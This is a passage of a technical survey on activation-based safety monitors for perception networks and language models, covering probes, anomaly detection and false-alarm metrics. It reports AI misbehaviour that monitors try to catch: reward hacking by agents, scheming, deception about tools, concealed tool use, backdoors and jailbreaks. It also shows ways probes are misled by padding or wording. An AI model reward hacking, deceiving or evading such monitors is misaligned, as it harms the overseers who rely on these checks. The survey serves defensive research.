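|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.00 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | −1.00 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| Attention | −2.00 | −1.22 | −2.00 |
| MultiMax | −2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | −2.00 | 4.00 | −1.40 |

(The moving average gives −1 for the first conversation because it starts from 0.)

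Only the maximum of rolling means gets all three right. MultiMax and the moving average raise a false alarm over the stray token, and such false alarms become more likely as conversations get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored this high at random, about 10% of conversations with 10,000 tokens would contain at least one such token, as would nearly all conversations with a million. In the Gemini tests, the mean missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the maximum of rolling means missed 3%. Some versions of MultiMax raised many false alarms on long harmless prompts.

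However, a maximum is the wrong rule when the property belongs to the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to recognise high-stakes conversations, and the mean and two kinds of weighted average worked best. They suggest that judging the stakes often depends on context from every token. The two maximum rules came close only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words in them reveal the stakes. Scoring only the last token consistently did poorly.

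Changing the pooling rule after training can also make a probe perform worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took probes trained on the last token of each text, applied them to every token, and kept the highest score. This lowered the AUROC in every case. Weights that work at one position may not work at others. The result isn't evidence against maximum pooling in general, since none of the probes had been trained on all the tokens.

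A monitor that runs while the model is writing also has to update its score after each token. With attention pooling, the monitor needs only two running totals for each head, one for the numerator of the weighted average and one for the denominator. It adds the new token's contribution to both and divides, which accounts for the change in the relative weights of all the earlier tokens. The monitor of Alfano and colleagues instead uses a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the conversation from one token to the next.

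### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues studied how well a probe trained on artificial conversations works on real ones. They called an interaction high-stakes if the text indicated that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as medical or investment advice can.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the training data. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it first invent situations and then write realistic requests for each, in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each example, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded examples with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8. They also used a classifier based only on which words occur to find and remove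 examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The six test sets had about 6,500 examples, half of them high-stakes. Five contained natural text, including medical transcripts, writing about mental health and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The sixth contained synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. None of the six was made for the study, and they differed considerably from the training data.

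The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized text monitors, which were language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Some of these monitors followed written instructions to classify conversations, and others had learned from the same synthetic examples as the probes. The probes did better than all the monitors with one billion parameters but worse than the largest, which had 27 and 70 billion.

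The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor detected 55%. The paper acknowledges that neither would be good enough to act on its own where a false alarm directly affects a user.

Live traffic would probably be harder than these tests, because the researchers discarded ambiguous conversations from the test sets and a deployed monitor would have to judge those too. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by predicting GPT-4o's labels, even where people would disagree with them. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that people largely agreed with the labels.

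The researchers then tried to mislead the attention probe with their own prompts. In one, a user asked whether it was wrong to have carried a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified this as high-stakes, but removing the word "emergency" changed the classification. Adding a request for a holiday itinerary before a question about how to harass people lowered the score, much as the harmless tokens did in the example above. In another prompt, the word "jammer" received a high value score, but most of the attention weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

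Training the probe on an additional 32 real, labelled conversations from the datasets on which it would be tested improved it significantly. With more such examples, it outperformed even the 70-billion-parameter monitor that followed written instructions. The text monitors didn't get this extra training, so the result doesn't show which kind of monitor benefits more from it.

### Why probes cost so little

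Each token in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per layer. The attention probe in the high-stakes study multiplies them once by its query weights and once by its value weights, which the paper counts as 16,384 operations per token. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many as the probe. A monitor with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion, more than eight million times as many as the probe. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes have more parts, estimate that theirs use over 10,000 times less computation than a text monitor.

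These figures count only the probe's own calculation, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. An auditor who has only stored transcripts would have to run Llama-3.3-70B again to get them. Even stopping at layer 31, that would take roughly 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the 8-billion-parameter text monitor uses. The figures also leave out training, which takes little computation for a probe once someone has supplied the labels.

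A probe also has to work inside the software that serves the model to many users at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes this way. A probe can run as part of text generation, which lets it stop a response before the next token. It can also run alongside text generation, which adds no delay but means it may flag a problem later. When Alfano and colleagues ran their monitor on an additional graphics processor with 64 simultaneous users, the model produced text 0.6% more slowly.

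Another possible reason to read activations is that they may contain information that the text doesn't. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much monitors' accuracy depends on the computations that produced an answer. The monitors had to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or because of an instruction hidden in the output of a software tool. They were small sets of additional weights that could read the whole preceding conversation, rather than simple probes.

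Some monitors were trained on the model's original activations, and others on its activations when it reread the conversation paraphrased, in a different format or after an additional instruction. For Qwen3-14B, the mean AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the same words in a different format and 0.88 with a paraphrase. Across the models and tasks, monitors trained on the original activations never outperformed the best alternative by more than 0.014.

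The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, so they do seem to carry some additional information. But for these tasks at least, most of the benefit of reading them during the conversation is that it takes almost no extra computation.

### Polynomial probes and single neurons

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of neuron activations, so it can't capture interactions between them. Suppose text is harmful when two activations have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No choice of weights separates the harmful pairs from the harmless ones. A probe that also received the product of the two activations could separate them, because the product is 1 for the harmful pairs and −1 for the harmless ones.

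Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with such products:

s = b + wᵀz + zᵀWz + terms with products of three, four and five activations

z is the mean activation vector of the prompt, and the matrix W holds a weight for every pair of neurons. The Mahalanobis score used in perception also weights products of pairs of activations, but it takes the weights from the covariance of normal data, whereas the polynomial probe learns them from labelled examples. For a layer with 5,376 neurons, W would have about 29 million entries, so the researchers built it from 64 vectors, which reduces the number of learned values to about 344,000.

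The probe was trained one term at a time. The linear term came first, and its weights stayed fixed while the term for products of two activations was trained, and so on up to products of five. A developer can therefore stop after any term and still have a working probe. The monitor can also compute the higher terms only for prompts where the lower ones give an uncertain result.

On WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the improvement was small. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale up to 100. On Google's Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe scored 88.03 and the full polynomial 88.86. Across four language models, the gain ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points, though it was larger for some categories of harm. One practical advantage of the polynomial over a small neural network of similar size is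 that developers can calculate exactly how much each pair of neurons added to the score. But the contributions are spread over many pairs, and people can't easily tell what a given pair represents.

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, for part of the design work. It started with an attention probe and produced a variant of MultiMax. The variant performed about as well as the maximum of rolling means, and the difference was not statistically significant.

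Single neurons can serve as detectors without any labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, searched open-weight models for neurons whose activity already corresponded to the kind of text they wanted to find. For each neuron, they had the passages that activated it most strongly, an automatically written description, and a readout of what it contributed to the model's output. An AI agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons.

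Such neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could be useful for detecting a new kind of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet. Such a detector depends on someone having interpreted the neuron correctly, whereas the pattern and box monitors work without anyone knowing what a neuron responds to.

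### Probes and perception monitors compared

The table compares typical designs, and both fields have exceptions.

| | Perception monitors | Probes on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Activations from images that the network handled correctly | Prompts, passages or conversations labelled as bad or harmless, often by another language model |
| Target | Any activations that don't match the record | One chosen property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, high stakes or reward hacking |
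| Alarm unit | An image or a detected object | A prompt, a passage, a conversation or an agent's whole task |
| Pooling | None across time; some monitors summarise the positions within an image | Always needed when the alarm covers more than one token; the best rule depends on whether the property is local or belongs to the whole text |
| Cost in operation | Less than a millisecond per image for boxes; nearest-neighbour monitors need much more memory | About a millionth of the computation of a text monitor with 8 billion parameters, if the activations are already available |
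| Main effort in building | Choosing the layer, the summary and the coarseness | Collecting and labelling examples |

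## Should a monitor look for the unfamiliar, the wrong or the harmful?

A monitor that compares a network's activations with a record of normal ones can detect that a case is unusual. The engineer who installs it usually wants to know whether the network's answer is wrong, while a chatbot's developer wants to know whether a request or an answer is harmful. These properties overlap only partly, so a monitor can be good at detecting one and poor at detecting another.

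### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defined the unfamiliar and the wrong as two separate sets. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, f(x) the network's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The network's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input x outside D_f is out-of-model-scope (OMS), meaning that this network gets it wrong. The in-distribution domain, D_ID, contains every input from the same distribution as the training data, and an input outside it is out-of-distribution (OOD). A perfect OMS monitor raises an alarm exactly when x ∉ D_f, and a perfect OOD monitor exactly when x ∉ D_ID.

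Each network has its own scope. Retraining can bring some inputs into that scope and push others out, which changes the ideal OMS monitor. D_ID depends only on the training data, so it is the same for every network trained on that data.

The paper illustrates the difference with a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network still recognised a cat in a photograph brightened by a factor of four, so that image is OOD but within scope. It misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog from the test images, so that image is in-distribution but out of scope. A perfect OOD monitor would reject the correct answer about the cat, making the system less available, and accept the wrong answer about the frog, making it less safe.

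It is also hard to say where D_ID ends. The network classified 93.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Nothing in these figures marks the point at which an image becomes OOD. D_f has a clear boundary as long as somebody knows the correct answers, and for labelled test images somebody does. (Extreme corruption can blur this boundary too. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their brightest images still shows a dog, and if nobody can tell, Ω(x) is in doubt.)

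The same monitor can serve either purpose. OOD and OMS differ in what counts as a success when researchers test it.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin and colleagues then measured how well OOD detection works as a substitute for detecting errors. They took ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers, and paired each collection with nine sets of unusual images. Three of the nine sets showed new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to mislead the network. This gave 27 test sets and, with two network designs, 54 scenarios.

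The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector by flagging every unusual image and accepting every ordinary one. On images of new classes, its median detection rate for the network's errors was below 0.93, and it did worse on corrupted and attacked images.

In a test set of 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 unusual ones, a network with the CIFAR-10 accuracies above would get 630 of the ordinary images wrong. The perfect OOD detector would miss all 630 errors because it accepts every ordinary image.

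| Unusual images | Errors on them | Share of all errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 10,000 | 94% | 0 |
| Brightened by a factor of three | 4,480 | 88% | 5,520 |

The network always misclassifies an input whose class isn't among its labels, so a monitor never rejects a correct answer by flagging such inputs. When it flags brightened images, however, it rejects more correct answers than wrong ones.

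Even these detection rates depend on half the images being unusual. If only 1% of 10,000 images showed new classes, the network would make about 624 errors on ordinary images and 100 on new ones. The perfect OOD detector would then catch 14% of the errors. A vehicle that mostly operates in familiar conditions is closer to this case than to the test sets.

Real monitors are imperfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which can help them catch errors. The pattern monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka caught 82 of 119 errors on digits of the same kind as its training data. An OOD test would count all 82 as false alarms.

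The choice of target also changed which monitor performed best. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors across the 54 scenarios, including the box monitor and the Mahalanobis distance. The box monitor had the highest detection rate for the network's errors, but not for unusual images. An engineer who wants to catch errors could therefore choose the wrong monitor by relying on OOD results.

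The same reasoning affects how engineers should build the record of normal activations. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These belong in the record if the monitor is meant to recognise training data, but not if it is meant to recognise correct answers. A misclassified image often produces activations far from the rest of its class, and a single such vector can greatly enlarge a box. Leaving these images out raised the box monitor's mean detection rate from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of alarms that were correct stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although a statistical test found a slight decline. The gain in detection was small but consistent across the scenarios, and leaving the images out takes almost no extra work.

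Dario and colleagues propose dividing the work among three monitors. In their runway system, an ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the stated limits for an approach. An OOD monitor checks only the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. The OMS monitor is the box monitor on the network's activations. Dario and colleagues argue that unusual activations can come from an unusual image or from the network's error in processing an ordinary one, and that an activation monitor can't distinguish between the two. Researchers should therefore judge every activation monitor by the network's errors, even one that its designers call an OOD detector.

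### Checking for the features a network relies on

An activation monitor can also look for signs that the network has found the information it needs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built such a monitor for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. According to their paper, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) identifies three things to monitor: the model's input, its output and its "situation representation", or internal picture of the surroundings. They consider monitoring of the situation representation the least developed of the three.

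Their network divides an image into 256 patches and computes 384 activations for each. The researchers searched for 512 directions in this activation space, called atoms, so that a sum of at most eight approximates each patch's activations. They then tried to separate content atoms, which represent the runway, from style atoms, which represent the look of the picture. The training images came from a flight simulator and three providers of satellite or aerial imagery. The researchers classified an atom as content if it was active about equally often in images from all four sources, and as style if it was active mainly in images from one or two. The network's final step placed 82% of its weight on content atoms.

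The monitor estimates the probability that an image contains enough of the structure the network relies on:

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if it isn't, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training can't make b positive or any weight βⱼ negative. With b = −2 and no active atoms, p is 0.12 and the monitor treats the answer as untrustworthy. Two active atoms with weights of 1.5 each raise p to 0.73. Training also pushes most weights to zero. In the reported example, 34 atoms remained, and 78% of them were content atoms.

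The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the easy task of distinguishing pictures containing the runway from pictures cropped so that all four corners were outside the frame. The paper calls the cropped pictures "out-of-model-scope", a narrower use of the term than in the definition by Guérin and colleagues. The network can still misplace the corners when a picture shows a runway and activates the right atoms. Its median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error 4.4, so some errors were much larger than usual. According to the paper, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The experiment didn't test whether the monitor catches such errors.

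This kind of monitor has an advantage over a distance score because its alarm can show which features are missing. But an active atom can only make an alarm less likely, so an unexpected vehicle on the runway wouldn't trigger one as long as enough runway features remained visible.

### What counts as wrong for a language model

The definition of OMS requires a correct answer Ω(x), but most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. Many different emails can satisfy a request for a polite refusal. Developers therefore choose a narrower property to detect, and they have to decide whether it belongs to the input, to something the model is about to do, or to the finished output.

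Suppose a user asks for ransomware and the model refuses. Another user asks the model to repair a program, and the model deletes the test that the program fails. A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests would flag the first case even though the model refused, and would miss the deleted test because the request was harmless.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a prompt is harmful. The monitor is a small neural network that takes as input the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the prompt's last token, a vector of 4,096 activations. Its training labels describe only the prompts, so it isn't trained to predict whether the model would comply.

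Predicting a model's future action requires labels for what the model did afterwards. The prediction can come early enough to prevent the action, but the model may still change course. Judging the finished output avoids this uncertainty, but by then an agent may already have caused harm. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, judged whole conversations, partly because a model can answer an unsafe prompt safely.

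### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Some researchers have avoided choosing a property to look for by applying the older field's approach to language models. They record activations from normal use and flag whatever differs. They call this mechanistic anomaly detection when the aim is to catch a model producing its answers in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The idea is appealing because supervisors would only need to notice when a model departs from its normal process, without having to understand everything it computes.

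To test this, Johnston and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They fitted the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names from each group. All the test questions were therefore somewhat unfamiliar, and the detectors had to find those on which the model used the faulty rule.

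The Mahalanobis distance reached a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. For Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on each arithmetic task but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the others, about as good as guessing. On some of those, Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor for questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, where Llama had learned it.

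The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral, the detector's AUROC was 0.828 for questions on which the two rules agreed and 0.790 for those on which they differed, so it detected the change in how the model worked about equally well whether or not the change caused a mistake. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims for this, but if the goal were to catch wrong answers, many of these detections would be false alarms.

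An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and detection was often much easier. The researchers suspected that the detectors were recognising the name. A novelty detector has no information about which differences matter, so it can score well by detecting a difference that the test's designers introduced by accident.

### Backdoors, jailbreaks and plain requests

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitored how activations change from one layer to the next. If h_ℓ is the activation vector of layer ℓ at the last token of the prompt, the change is

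δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ

For each layer, the monitor measures how far this change is from the average change over 200 clean examples, dividing each coordinate by its usual spread. It combines the layers into one score with a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for some layers varying together. The monitor decides after the model has read the prompt and before the model writes the first word, so it is meant to predict misbehaviour.

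The researchers tested it on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that a particular trigger activates. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model has to process. The table gives the range of detection rates across four models:

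| Input | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character | 92–100% |
| Jailbreaks with a computer-optimised string of characters | 65.5–99% |
| Hidden text instructions | 100% |
| Malicious code hidden in programming questions | 43–100% |
| Harmful requests without any jailbreak | 27–92% |

For backdoors, an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of the triggered prompts got past the monitor, at false-alarm rates of 12.5% to 15.7%. These averages leave out two models that showed the backdoor behaviour even without the trigger. In each of them, about 77% of the triggered prompts got through. The researchers excluded them because the method assumes that clean inputs produce normal behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for the experiment, but an operator who received such a model might not know that it was violated.

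The last row of the table is the most informative about harm. On Llama-3, the monitor flagged only 27% of the harmful requests that came without a jailbreak, so on that model it mostly detected the jailbreak. The rate was highest on Qwen2.5-14B, where plain harmful requests also produced unusual activations. Min and colleagues interpret this as the larger model distinguishing harmful content better.

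*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared novelty detectors with a linear probe. The novelty detectors received about 206,000 safe examples per model and no harmful ones. The activations came from the last token of the model's own answer. The test covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks.

The researchers' own detectors use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands. The detectors sort the safe examples into clusters, as the box monitor does, and use only a small part of the features to judge a new input. One version measures how badly a cluster's own adapted autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The table gives ranges for the five models with at least eight billion parameters:

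| Detector | Harmful examples used | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.97–0.99 | 91–96% |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 0.84–0.91 | 41–64% |
| Adapted autoencoders | None | 0.90–0.92 | 45–72% |

Novelty clearly carries some information about harm in these tests. But at the same false-alarm rate, the adapted autoencoders missed 28% of the harmful cases even on the model where they did best, while the probe never missed more than 10%. The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it assumes that developers know in advance which harms will occur.

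### Is novelty a sign of harm?

Unfamiliar input is probably a less useful warning sign for a general-purpose language model than for a runway detector. A runway detector is designed for a stated set of conditions, so an image outside them is suspect. But people use a general-purpose language model for requests that nobody planned for, so a new language, a new programming library or an odd piece of fiction is part of its normal work.

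Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two new kinds of harmless text, everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help. One of their detectors fell to an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning a random harmful text usually scored lower than a random harmless one.

A small labelled sample largely fixed this. Harmful texts and new harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters, so the researchers could adjust the scores cluster by cluster. With 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, the AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. However, the detector still needed harmful examples, though far fewer than a probe normally needs.

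The case for novelty detection is that developers can't collect examples of a harm they haven't imagined. Feng and colleagues examined this by training their own safety classifiers, called guard models, on data from which they had excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added a Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. The distance used the guard model's activations, not those of the model under observation. The table shows the detection rates for a guard model with nine billion parameters, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations:

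| Failure absent from the training data | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Concealed tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The guard model alone detected 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on. The paper reports that adding novelty detection raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include the familiar kind. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds, the rate rose from 31% to 38%. So the examples a classifier trains on limit what it can find, and novelty detection recovers a small part of the loss.

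Collecting more varied examples wasn't a complete solution either. The researchers trained guard models on six of the seven failures and tested them on the remaining one. The added variety clearly helped with some failures, such as scheming, but for most it added little beyond what separate guard models, each trained on one extra failure, had already caught.

The novelty detector caused many false alarms when the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model and novelty detector together flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the record of normal data, the combination flagged 7.6% and detected as many failures as before. This repair takes little work, and harmless examples are much easier to find than examples of an unknown harm. But somebody has to notice each new kind of harmless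 use first, and the experiment doesn't show whether examples in one language would help with another.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for detecting the unfamiliar. They argue that safety should rest on a description of safe use, because attackers can always find something missing from a list of harms. Their system, T3, learned from about 40,000 safe prompts and represents texts with three language encoders instead of the monitored model's activations. When each system was set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts and the best competing system flagged 75.2%.

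This result is less convincing than it looks because the safe texts came from chatbot instruction datasets and the harmful ones from tweets, so a detector could do well by telling instructions from tweets. A fair test would also need harmless tweets. The paper's results on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, are more relevant. It reports 75% fewer mistaken refusals there than traditional methods. The paper's main premise is that attacks have to depart from natural language. That may be true of many jailbreaks, but a harmful question can use ordinary wording, as the results of Min and colleagues on Llama-3 suggest.

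*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses novelty for a more modest purpose. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new input to the average of the safe training examples and to the average of the unsafe ones:

d_min(x) = min(d_safe(x), d_unsafe(x))

It flags the input as OOD only if d_min exceeds a threshold, meaning that the input resembles neither group. Like an alarm from the pattern monitor, this flag means that the classifier's decision has little support in the training data. It doesn't indicate whether the input is harmful. This is probably the safest way to interpret novelty in a language model, because it leaves the judgement about harm to something else.

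### When misconduct is normal

Novelty detection fails if the bad behaviour is common. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, described in September 2026, address such a case. The company ran three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three widely used tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs. A monitor that took ordinary runs as its baseline would therefore have treated reward hacking as normal.

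A test of the output could also miss an agent that copies a remembered solution after being told to work one out, because the program it submits may be correct. Here Ω(x) is satisfied and the user's request may be harmless, so a monitor has to detect how the model reached its answer. The probes target this conduct directly. The high rates partly reflect a broad definition, since Goodfire's examples include copying from memory and reasoning about hidden tests as well as more serious cheating.

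The company searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated its probe, to see what the probe responds to. One was about processors that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests. Another was about a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in the image that it would need later. The probe was built from examples of code, but neither passage is code, so the probe seems to respond to a broader idea of gaming a test. However, the passages only describe cheating, so an agent that reviews another agent's work for cheating might activate the probe without doing anything wrong.

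Goodfire sells such monitors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that reward hacking is widespread and that probes can find it. Separate research supports the idea that activations can reveal reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that they reliably distinguished it from benign behaviour in several families of fine-tuned models. The signal often appeared early in the model's reasoning and persisted, which would give a monitor time to stop a run before the model finished the hack.

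## How many false alarms do these monitors raise?

An operator deciding whether to install a monitor needs to know how many errors it would catch, how many it would miss, and how often false alarms would interrupt the system. The AUROC gives none of these numbers, because it doesn't depend on the monitor's threshold or on how often the network fails.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

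Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that fill this gap. In their simplest form, each answer from the network is either correct or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it. For n test images:

- safety gain (SG) = wrong answers rejected / n
- residual hazard (RH) = wrong answers accepted / n
- availability cost (AC) = correct answers rejected / n

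SG and RH add up to the network's error rate, e. The detection rate is SG/e, and the false-alarm rate is AC/(1 − e). Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and engineers attach it to two networks:

| Network's error rate | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 5% |

The AUROC can be the same in both rows, even though the monitor rejects one correct answer for every four errors it catches on the first network and about 62 correct answers for every error it catches on the second.

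The full definitions also allow some errors to matter more than others. They use a safety return, R_S, which adds up how safe the system will be in the time after the network's answer, and a mission return, R_M, which adds up its progress:

SG = average of [R_S with the monitor − R_S without it]

RH = average of [R_S with a perfect network − R_S with the monitor]

AC = average of [R_M without the monitor − R_M with it]

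Mistaking a stop sign for a 30 speed limit sign can then count as a more serious error than mistaking a 30 sign for a 20 sign.

### Counting by frame and by drive

Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake. Their monitor watched the contrast of the image and the consistency of detections from frame to frame, and it stopped the car when something looked wrong. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames, injecting faults such as smoke, sun glare and sensor noise, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

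| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents, and time the car kept moving | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

When scored frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with a modest number of false alarms. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. A single alarm ended the drive, so a false alarm early on eliminated all the driving time after it. The loss would be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the researchers injected faults and some of the stops probably followed real detection errors.

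A false alarm can also cause harm directly. In another test, a drone that had lost its position had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor rechecked each candidate site in finer detail. Guerin and colleagues found that the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally chose, because rejecting a safe site sometimes left only worse ones.

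Both results apply to language models. An alarm that halts an agent can end the user's whole task, as the emergency brake ended the drive, while an alarm that blocks one reply does much less harm. A cyber-misuse monitor that stops a defender from patching a server under attack makes that server less safe.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test their runway detector. They began with 12,212 synthetic images of landings and discarded the 36% that did not meet the detector's stated operating conditions. For instance, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10 degrees. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept images of five other runways for validation.

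The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The researchers counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. A position counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area they covered, which is stricter than the 50% many applications require. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

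The ODD, OOD and OMS monitors work in series. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column follows from them:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD (position and attitude) | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD (image properties) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS (activations) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
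| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The activation monitor caught about as many errors as either of the others and raised less than half as many false alarms. It still missed four fifths of the errors, and most of its alarms were false. When the monitors were combined, the number of errors caught was nearly the sum of what each caught alone, and so was the number of false alarms. The paper presents the increase in errors caught as evidence that the monitors complement one another.

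The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right in 20.2% of its alarms. The ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better. All three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%, so most of the full system's safety gain came from rejecting so many images.

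This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the stated conditions whether or not the network can handle them. An aircraft on a normal approach should rarely be outside those conditions. But even among the 79.5% of test images that the ODD monitor passed as within the stated position and attitude limits, the other two monitors wrongly rejected 19.1%. They caught errors on another 6.4% and missed two thirds of the errors in this group.

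For the second test, the researchers degraded the same images in five ways, at three strengths each. The table shows the strongest version of each, again as shares of all images:

| Degradation | Network wrong | Activation monitor: errors caught | Activation monitor: correct answers rejected | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% | 60.5% | 39.5% |
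| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 13.0% | 15.4% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 28.1% | 66.6% |
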